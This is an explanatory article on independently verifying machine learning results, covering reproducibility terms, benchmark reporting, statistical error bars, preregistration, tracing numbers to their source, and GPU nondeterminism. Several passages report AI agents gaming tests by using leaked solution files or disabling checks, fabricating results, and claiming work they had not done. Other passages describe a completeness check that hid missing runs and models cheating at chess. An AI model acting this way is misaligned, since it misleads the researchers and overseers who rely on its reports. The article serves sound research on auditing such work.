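# Independent Verification and Reproduction of Machine Learning Results

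## What it means for a machine learning result to be verified

Verifying a machine learning result means having someone other than its author check it. The result may be a model's score on a test, a finding that one method beats another, or a proof generated by a model. Most of the difficulties appear even in the simplest kind of report, such as a hypothetical company's announcement that "our model scores 85% on this benchmark."

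A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Developers keep other examples back as a test set, since a model could do well on its training examples just by memorising them. A benchmark is a shared test set with scoring rules that many people use to compare models.

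Training also depends on chance. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different model, and sometimes a very different one. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment in which 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small neural network, differed only in their seeds but ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

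The harness is the software that gives a model a benchmark's questions and grades its answers. The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, with tools, memory and repeated steps. People use these terms inconsistently. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, notes that many people call everything around the model a harness. The AI developer Anthropic distinguishes the "evaluation harness" from the "agent harness (or scaffold)", and its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold working together.

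Readers outside the company have to take much of its announcement on trust, including which model it tested. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One provider may, for instance, store the weights at lower precision or accept shorter inputs, so a customer may not get the same version of the model that scored 85%.

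The reader also cannot see whether the company used all the questions, whether the official answers are right, or whether the questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

Evaluation settings can greatly change the same model's score. They include the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, the amount of reasoning it does before answering, and the number of attempts it gets. For example, if a model has a 75% chance of solving each question on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, its expected score is 75% when only the first attempt counts. With three attempts, it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, when at least one must succeed, and 0.75³, or about 42%, when all three must succeed. Anthropic describes the last two conventions, which evaluators write as pass@k and pass^k, and considers each appropriate for some products. If a company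 reports only "85%", readers can't tell which convention it used.

Another language model often does the grading, and even a fixed rule can give the wrong grade. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

The reader is least likely to see the runs that the company did not report. It may have tried thirty prompts and published the best score. NAAIMES tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls the failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

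### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Scientists have words for checking each other's results, but they do not agree on what the words mean. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of computing's journals and conference proceedings, awards badges to papers whose results have stood up to a check. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines its terms in a line each:

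- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can get the same result with the author's own artifacts, meaning the code, data and other files behind the study.
- Replicability: an independent group can get the same result with artifacts that it has developed entirely by itself.

Until 2020, ACM used the last two terms the other way round. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced how this came about. The phrase "reproducible research" goes back to a 1992 paper from Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford, which processed seismic data and wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. Peng and colleagues, writing about epidemiology in 2006, reserved "replication" for a new study with new data, which is more demanding. In 2009 Drummond swapped the two words in a machine learning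 workshop paper, giving only "I think it reasonable" as his reason, and other writers followed. ACM adopted the swapped meanings in 2016, then reversed them to match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies of the same question that each gathered their own data. A team that writes new code and runs it on the old data has done neither. Its work does not fit ACM's terms neatly either, because ACM counts input datasets as artifacts and the team has developed only some of its own artifacts. This situation is common in machine learning, where researchers often share datasets. For this reason, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility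 in artificial intelligence*, find the National Academies' wording too strict. They prefer to ask whether independent investigators, working from what the original authors documented, reach the same conclusions. They also cite a survey in which 45% of the papers used repeatability, reproducibility and replicability interchangeably.

It is simpler to name each check after what the checker does. Four such names cover most of the ground.

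| Check | What the other party does | Question about the 85% claim | ACM's term since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Executes the company's own code on the company's own data | Does this code, with these questions, give 85%? | Reproducibility |
| Re-derivation | Builds the method again from its description, without the company's code | Does the method, as described, lead to a model this good? | Replicability, if the other party uses none of the company's data either |
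| Remeasurement | Tests the existing model again, on the same benchmark or on new questions of the same kind | Does the model still get about 85% when somebody else gives the test? | None |
| Refutation test | Picks a test that would probably expose the claim if it were false | If the model had merely memorised the answers, would that have come out? | None |

A report that calls a result "verified" should say which check the result passed. The checker must also be independent, meaning that they did not produce the result and do not rely on its author to decide whether it passes. A company should try to refute its own claim before release, but the claim remains unverified until somebody else has tested it.

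A new result can differ from the original and still count as agreeing with it. The first version of ACM's badge rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), requires only that the new result fall within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and that any difference not change the paper's main claims.

### The number, the method and the conclusion

The company's announcement combines a number (85%), a method (whatever was done to get such a model) and a conclusion the company hopes readers will draw, perhaps that the model is good at science. One of these can be right even if another is wrong.

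In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, Gundersen distinguishes three ways a second team can reproduce a result, using the example of an experiment in which an algorithm sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The team may get the same label for every picture, which Gundersen calls outcome reproducibility. It may get different labels, but the same statistical test on them still supports the conclusion that one algorithm beats another. Or it may use a different statistical test and still reach the original conclusion. Gundersen trusts a finding more when it holds under more changes to the experiment. Getting identical output from the same code on a second computer shows only that the result carries over to that computer.

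A rerun can confirm a score that came from a faulty test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. A rerun with the same answer key would repeat the grading errors, along with any cheating by the model. NAAIMES lists cases in which models scored highly without solving the task, by finding solution files left in the test environment or by disabling the checks that their code was failing.

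Desai and colleagues conclude that when outsiders repeat a computation without examining whether it is correct, they add almost nothing to what the original team's own repetition showed. That seems too harsh, because a rerun does rule out a mistyped or invented number. ACM admits that a rerun is a "weak form" of check but still considers it an important first step. Barba takes another argument for reruns from the statistician David Donoho and colleagues: if a second team writes its own program and gets a different answer, the only way to find the cause is to compare the two programs in detail, which requires the original code.

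Re-derivation has the opposite weakness, since it can fail even when nothing is wrong with the result. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens reported an "anomalous suspension" of water in a vacuum, but Robert Boyle could not reproduce it. Snelleman and colleagues recount that Huygens was then invited to the laboratory because the written account had not been enough.

Machine learning papers can easily leave such gaps. Gundersen counts up to 42 types of choice that can affect whether a result reproduces, and notes that differences in software or hardware alone can reverse a conclusion. Snelleman and colleagues examined 22 earlier attempts to reproduce highly cited AI studies. Success was less likely when the original study's code was poorly documented (a correlation of −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) or its settings were (−0.32). These figures are rough because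 there were so few attempts, and they don't prove that missing details caused the failures. But they make it unsafe to treat a failed re-derivation as a disproof.

The question may never arise for the company's model. Desai and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot retrain a large model because they lack the computing power and a full account of the training data. They have to test the finished model instead.

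The remaining case is a correct score that supports a false conclusion. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's blog post, recounts an example from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A newer model appeared to have improved at a task that involved querying a database. It had started capping the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The post is a secondhand account with no figures, but the logic does not depend on them. Rerunning the unrepaired harness would have reproduced the score difference, so finding the error in the explanation required changing the test.

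A conclusion can also be too broad for the test behind it, even if the test works well. Evaluators say a test has construct validity when it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks that developers cite most, consists of questions in chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%). If that were the company's benchmark, an accurately reported score of 85% would be good evidence of ability on chemistry and physics questions, but rather weak evidence of reasoning ability in general, let alone of ability in law or history.

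### Results that first appear in company posts

Much of this would be routine if headline results still reached the public mainly through journals and conferences, where reviewers can ask for missing details. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that developers now establish how good a model is largely through press releases and company blogs, where they choose which scores to show. The paper covers 139 model releases from 11 major developers in 2025, whose announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks in all.

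Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most widely used, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two companies' models will often find no benchmark on which both have published scores. The developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI featured ten of its own.

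Descriptions of what a benchmark measures also vary. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its creators present it as one, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all offered it as evidence of "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Rerunning the benchmark would not fix this problem, because the score may be accurate in each case while the conclusion drawn from it changes.

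The study covers only one year, so it describes the present state of company announcements but cannot measure the move away from reviewed papers, which it takes as its starting point. It also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, and these may contain some of the missing scores and settings. A benchmark that only one company reports can still be a good one. If the questions are public and the rival models are open to outside testing, somebody else can fill in the comparison.

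Verification requires someone who knows how to do the work in a way that others will accept. The US standards agency NIST wrote in its 2026 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". Outside criticism also does not always have much effect. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam that Baack and colleagues found came after FutureHouse had published its objections to the answers. Many of the mentions would be expected to come late because the benchmark was new that year, but the objections did not stop developers from adopting it.

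## Stating a claim so that it can fail, and recording where its numbers came from

Checking a claim requires knowing what would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation could disprove it. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many reports of reasoning and discovery by large language models fail this test. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Most reports leave out the transcripts, so readers can't tell how much of an idea came from the scientists' prompts, and few mention failed attempts. Outsiders also can't search the training data to see whether a "new" finding was already in it.

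Mossel wants the training algorithm, training data, model and full transcript to be public. Most claims can be checked with less. Anyone with the expertise can check a proof without knowing which model wrote it, and an outsider can refute a closed model's score as long as the company keeps the tested version available. The full set of records matters most for claims about where a result came from, such as a claim that a model found a proof without human help.

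### The parts of a checkable claim

The claim "Our method outperforms prior methods" is very hard to refute. If another team tests the method and finds that it does worse, the authors can reply that they meant a different benchmark, model or rival method. The table below rewrites the claim for an imaginary prompting method (a fixed way of wording questions to a language model) tested on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 science questions.

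| Part of the claim | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Model version | One named model, in a dated release that its developer will keep available |
| Method and rival | The new prompt against the best published prompt, with equal effort spent on tuning each |
| Data | All 198 questions, with the official answers |
| Metric | Percentage of answers that match the official ones, with one attempt per question in each run |
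| Settings | The full text of both prompts, the randomness setting and the limit on reasoning length |
| Number of runs | Five complete runs per prompt, averaged |
| Expected value | 88% for the new prompt and 85% for the old one, a gain of 3 points |
| Tolerance | 2 points either way on the gain |
| Refuting observation | Another team repeats the test and finds a gain of less than 1 point |

A claim about a training method would also have to give the number of training runs, because scores vary from one seed to another.

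The row about the rival is there because researchers have a reason to tune their own method heavily and leave the rival untuned, as Jessica Hullman points out in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post on a statistics blog. In the comments, she also separates two claims that papers often blur: that somebody found a model that beats a simpler method on this dataset, and that this type of model beats the simpler method on this type of task. The table supports only the first kind of claim. Supporting the second would take many more models and benchmarks.

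Authors can also state the tolerance as a rule. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistOne* when they audited papers written by AI systems. They ran each task's scoring program five times and accepted a reported score if it was within 1% or three standard deviations of the five-run average, whichever was wider. If the five scores averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the tolerance would be 0.3, so a reported 20.2 would pass and 20.5 would fail. They excluded one task because its score included running time, which depends on the computer.

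### How far chance can move a score

A model's score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Each question scores 1 or 0. For a model that gets a share p of such questions right, the variance of one question's score is p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent questions divides that variance by n. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool of similar questions:

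standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 80% to 90%. If evaluators drew many tests of this size from the same pool of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy.

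The reasonable tolerance therefore depends on which questions a team uses. Reusing the same 198 questions removes this kind of luck, so the team's score should differ from the original by much less than 5 points. If the team writes 198 new questions, luck in the choice of both sets affects the comparison, and its score could differ by about 7 points without contradicting the original.

Suppose a second model scores 88% on a separate set of 198 questions. Its standard error is 2.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.3²), or 3.4. The 95% interval for the 3-point lead runs from about −4 to +10, so either model could be better. Each model would have to answer about 1,000 questions for the interval around a 3-point lead to just exclude zero.

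Giving both models the same questions makes the estimate of the difference between them much more precise. Suppose the first model gets 168 right and the second gets 174. On 190 questions, the models are both right or both wrong. Of the other eight, only the second model is right on seven and only the first is right on one. If each question scores +1 when only the second model is right, −1 when only the first is, and 0 otherwise, the average is still 3 points, but its standard error falls from 3.4 points to 1.4, and the interval now runs from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

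Pairing works because a hard question tends to be hard for both models, and the shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the models would differ on about 46 questions and pairing would not help. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers publish these paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores.

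But the second model's lead now depends on eight questions. If the models were equally good, each question would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The lead is therefore not significant by the usual 5% standard. The interval excluded zero because the formula made it too narrow.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, explain why this happens. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of an average of independent scores approaches a bell curve as the number of scores grows. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, each for a model whose true accuracy they knew. Even at 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

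The formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%. A model that solves all 15 problems on the AIME, a mathematics competition, gets a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising. For 15 out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%. For 168 out of 198, it runs from 79% to 89%, almost the same as the simple formula gives, so the choice of method hardly matters for a single score in that range.

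The calculations so far treat the questions as independent. An evaluator learns less from ten questions about one passage, or ten attempts at the same question, than from ten unrelated questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for this dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small.

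Many papers don't report how uncertain their results are. Hullman describes a review by Kapoor and Narayanan of research that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Of the 12 papers with available code and data, nine gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. In one paper, the test data included only 11 outbreaks of war, so the score depended on very few events.

### Committing to a prediction before the result

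Error bars are valid only if researchers report whatever they find. Suppose a company tests its model on thirty separate sets of 198 questions and publishes only the best score. If the model's true accuracy is 85%, the published score will be about 90% on average.

Preregistration makes it harder to change a claim after seeing the results. Before seeing any results, researchers write down the claim, the data and analysis they will use to test it, and the result that would refute it. They deposit a dated copy with a third party so that readers can later compare the paper with the plan. Researchers may still depart from the plan, but they have to report the changes.

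Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, followed much of this procedure when they built a program that traces numbers in a paper to the files behind them. They fixed its main settings before anyone labelled numbers by hand. During labelling they noticed that the program was counting a paper's own text as evidence, so they corrected it, disclosed the change and reported that it had not altered the test results. They then drew a fresh sample of papers for a final test. They do not describe depositing the plan with anyone, so readers have to trust their account of the order of events.

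A plan is also of little use if nobody compares the work with it. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on scientific research, the agent Claude Fable 5 planned to try four families of functions at two settings. Its launch script left out all four runs at one setting. The agent then built its completeness check from the script instead of the plan, and the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

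Sometimes researchers need to fix a prediction without showing it to anyone, or to keep the answers to a test out of future training data. They can use a hash commitment:

1. The researcher writes the prediction or answer in a file and adds a long random string.
2. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns the file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same one.
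3. The researcher publishes the fingerprint somewhere that another party dates and controls.
4. After the test, the researcher releases the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and see whether it matches.

The random string keeps a rival from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only "85%", a rival could compute the fingerprint of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the one that matched.

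A matching fingerprint shows that the file existed when the fingerprint was published and has not changed since. The researcher can't quietly revise the prediction, and the owner of a hidden answer key can't change the key after seeing the models' answers. Mathematicians have published encrypted answers to test problems for similar reasons.

But a researcher could publish fingerprints of a hundred different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A public list of every commitment made under one name guards against this, because readers can see which ones were never opened. The date of a commitment also doesn't show that the experiment hadn't already been run. Someone else has to hold the data or run the test to establish that. A commitment doesn't make its contents correct, either. A commitment to the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam would have preserved the wrong answers along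 with the right ones.

Preregistering a test does not ensure that anyone will run it. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) preregistered a demanding test of whether a combination of existing tools could do the same job as their own publishing protocol. They had not yet run the test when they released the paper.

### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

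A reader needs to know that a published number came from the experiment the paper describes. The record that links the number to the experiment is called the number's provenance.

Palisade, a group that demonstrates AI risks to policymakers, keeps such records for all its experiments. Volkov (2025), in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, describes how this worked in a study of models that cheated at chess. An outside service logged every exchange with the models, so the team couldn't edit the logs afterwards. The team stored all the scoring data with the code, and software rebuilt the charts and the paper from those files. A reader who doubts a figure of 13% in a chart can trace it to the individual grades and then to the original logs. Volkov says that a critic who attacked one of Palisade's papers in a widely read Twitter thread retracted the charge after the team showed them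 the data.

Meng and colleagues, at Google, propose a general standard for such links, which they call Chain-of-Evidence. It covers four kinds of claim:

- A citation must lead to a real publication that says what the paper reports.
- A number must lead to a recorded output, such as a log entry.
- A description of a method must lead to code that carries it out.
- A conclusion must follow from numbers and methods that have passed their own checks.

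The standard applies equally to human authors. It doesn't cover claims that need expert judgement, such as whether an experiment was sensible.

The protocol from Tiltack and colleagues deals with edits to a claim. A manager might approve one version, after which an editor strengthens the wording and someone drops a caveat from the web page. The evidence and the signature are genuine, but they belong to the earlier version. The protocol therefore ties six things to the exact version to be published: the evidence, the runs and files, a statement of what the authors did and did not measure, the human approval, the text that readers see, and the history of later challenges and corrections. Each of the six checks ends in a pass, a specific failure or a finding that the answer can't be determined, and publication requires all six to pass.

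The design is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from formal models and from tests by its own developers. No publisher has tried it in ordinary use. The protocol also doesn't guarantee that an approved claim is true, because someone can record a badly designed experiment without error.

### Fabricated and misplaced numbers in papers written by AI

Recording where numbers came from has become more urgent because AI agents now run experiments and write them up, often unsupervised. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine learning research tasks. In eight of them, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that this often happened after a program crashed or a software package was missing. The agent then made up data, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate results.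 One human reviewer became suspicious because a method that guessed at random scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5.

That test was small, and the model it tested is now several generations old. In 2026, Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems, including their own, ScientistOne. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Description matched the code |
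|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Many of the wrong scores had ordinary causes. One AI Scientist v2 paper reported 25.39, although the program it submitted scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment with a different version of the program. Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores failed because the submitted programs needed files that the system had left out. AI Scientist v2 was also at a disadvantage because its creators designed it for a different kind of task. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between description and code.

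ScientistOne ranked first, but its developers also wrote the standard, built the system to meet it and ran the audit. Human reviewers confirmed every score problem, rule violation and reference problem the audit flagged, but no independent party has repeated the comparison. Even ScientistOne produced one paper that described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, although the code contained no language model.

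Lee and colleagues set harder problems in *Into the Unknown*. They asked nine agents to each carry out 15 research projects that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, where a single violation meant failure. The code and the paper disagreed in 90 of them, numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and passed off as computed. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the rest, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but no paper from any agent met all the scientists' requirements.

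GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have helped its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5, from a rival company, grade 30 of the papers again. In Claude's grading, too, papers by OpenAI's models had the fewest problems, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on the judge.

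They also labelled 256 numbers from these papers by hand to find out what had gone wrong with the bad ones. Fifty-three had no proper support. Forty-seven of these appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different quantity. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave 1.57 as the extra cost of a quantum circuit, when the matching entry was a step's running time in seconds. The other six numbers did not appear in the available files, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way.

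Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check, since it would have accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on the matching entry. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches well and better than all ten. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported. Most of the numbers it did not certify were supported too, so a person should check those rather than assume they are unsupported.

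In 99 of the papers, the program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, and that the gap isn't due to more readable files. They argue that the program recognises supported numbers equally well for all agents, because it certified about half of those in the labelled sample both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the rest. But they had deliberately drawn about 40% of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which would make those rates more similar. The OpenAI agents may just label their files in a way that the program reads more easily.

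Tracing numbers also doesn't show whether the code does what the paper describes. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined both in reports by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They checked 96 of its projects by hand, with help from AI models. The reported results were reproducible in 33, but in eight of those the code departed from the description or had another serious fault, such as test answers leaking into training. Their auditing tool, ReAgent, caught seven of the eight. Across all 96 projects, it found 23 of the 28 with such inconsistencies, and its published accuracy figures imply 16 false alarms among the other 68. ReAgent is useful for deciding where a person should look first, but it makes too many mistakes to be relied on for the final verdict.

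ReAgent also distinguishes wrong numbers from numbers that nobody can test. In one project it got 30.66 where the report gave 32.24, and traced the problem to a file that held a web page instead of the trained model. The researchers had to set aside 92 of AutoSOTA's 188 released projects before the audit began. In 79 of those, the data or the trained model was unavailable.

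## Rerunning the authors' code and data

Missing files kept most of those 92 projects out of the audit, a familiar problem for anyone who tries to rerun published work. The checker has to obtain the artifacts, rebuild the software environment, run the command that should produce the result, and compare the output with the paper.

### What goes wrong at each step

The checker needs the code, the data and, if the experiment starts from a trained model, the model's weights. Authors sometimes have good reasons to withhold them. Patient records are private, for instance, and Twitter typically lets researchers share only the ID numbers of the posts they collected (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026, *From Guidelines to Practice*). In other cases, authors upload the code for their method but forget the script that calculated a table.

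Published code may also lack a licence. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) reports that only about half of the 1,008 code repositories it examined had one. The repositories were linked from papers at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Without a licence, the terms of GitHub, which hosts the repositories, let other people view the code and copy it within the site, but not use it in other ways.

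Users often report obstacles, such as missing files, on a repository's page. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathered such reports for 1,149 recent papers and asked AI agents to find the problems by reading the paper and the code, without running anything. For about 90% of the papers, the best agent listed at least one problem related to a reported one. The test is lenient, because an agent that lists many problems has a good chance of matching one, but the result suggests that authors could catch many obstacles by having an agent read their code before release.

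Rebuilding the software environment is hard because research code relies on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain and keep changing. A newer version of a library may drop a function, so that the program stops, or change a default setting, so that the program runs but gives a different answer. The checker therefore needs the versions the authors used. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found the two usual files for listing libraries in a combined 39.2% of the ICML repositories, although some of the others may have listed their libraries elsewhere. These files sometimes give only the libraries' names, and a computer will then install the current versions. Authors can prevent this by running a single command that records the exact version of every installed library.

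Momeni and colleagues tested how much a ready-made environment helps by watching 47 people each try to run one program for social science research. Of the 18 who worked from the original public repositories, 13 succeeded. With better instructions, 16 of 19 did, and with better instructions and an environment already set up online, 9 of 10 did. With groups this small, the differences in success could be due to chance. Errors caused by the repositories, such as broken dependencies, fell significantly only for the people with the ready-made environment.

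Even when the code runs, it may use different settings from the original, including some that few authors would think to write down. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Llama 3.2 comes with a template that inserts the current date into the prompt. When the researchers' tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs used different prompts. This looked like a difference between processors, and it affected up to 37.6% of the prompts until the researchers used the same date in every run.

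A command can also finish successfully without running the experiment. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, warn that a script may build a table from results that the authors saved earlier. The numbers will then match the paper's, but this shows only that the authors copied them correctly. A checker can guard against this by moving the saved results elsewhere before running the script. If the script then stops because it can't find them, it was reading stored numbers instead of running the experiment.

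When the output doesn't match the paper, the pattern of the differences may reveal the cause. Dong and colleagues give an invented example in which a paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, with a tolerance of 0.001, but the script prints 0.64 and 0.36, the squares of the published numbers. The paper reports the root mean squared error, but the script left out the final square root. The published numbers were right, so the authors only had to correct the code.

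### Why identical code gives different numbers

Even with the right files, versions and settings, a rerun may not give exactly the published number. One reason is that the program may pick a new random seed each time. Fixing the seed removes that source of variation, but rounding can still cause small differences.

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

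- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller, but the order of addition still matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes an example with eight numbers that add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

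AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide long sums among many cores. Some programs add each core's share as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition, and sometimes the result, depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations a language model normally uses to produce an answer don't work this way, so this doesn't explain why models give varying answers to the same question, although many people thought it did. When the company repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

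The variation comes mainly from other users' requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the program divides up its sums. The server may therefore do slightly different calculations for the same question, depending on how busy it is.

These tiny differences can change a language model's answer because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

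In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The company then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. With these versions, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short texts, or about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. LMSYS still recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing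 results. Outsiders testing a closed model over the internet can benefit from this remedy only if the company running the server turns it on.

Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, so that difference would not affect a test score, but other differences do. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that batching made the score of one unchanged prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, vary between 61.0% and 64.3%. This 3.3-point range is slightly larger than the 3-point gain in the imaginary claim about GPQA Diamond. Long answers were the most sensitive to batching.

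The effect is also hard to predict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt that got the same answer alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different answer in a batch of eight.

Different types of GPU may divide up sums and round numbers differently, so a model's answers can differ between them even when they don't depend on the batch. Cooper and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test varied by up to 9%, or about three of the test's 30 problems, across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Cooper and colleagues wrote operations for the parts of a model that do most of the arithmetic, and these gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU. Results from the other parts could in principle still differ.

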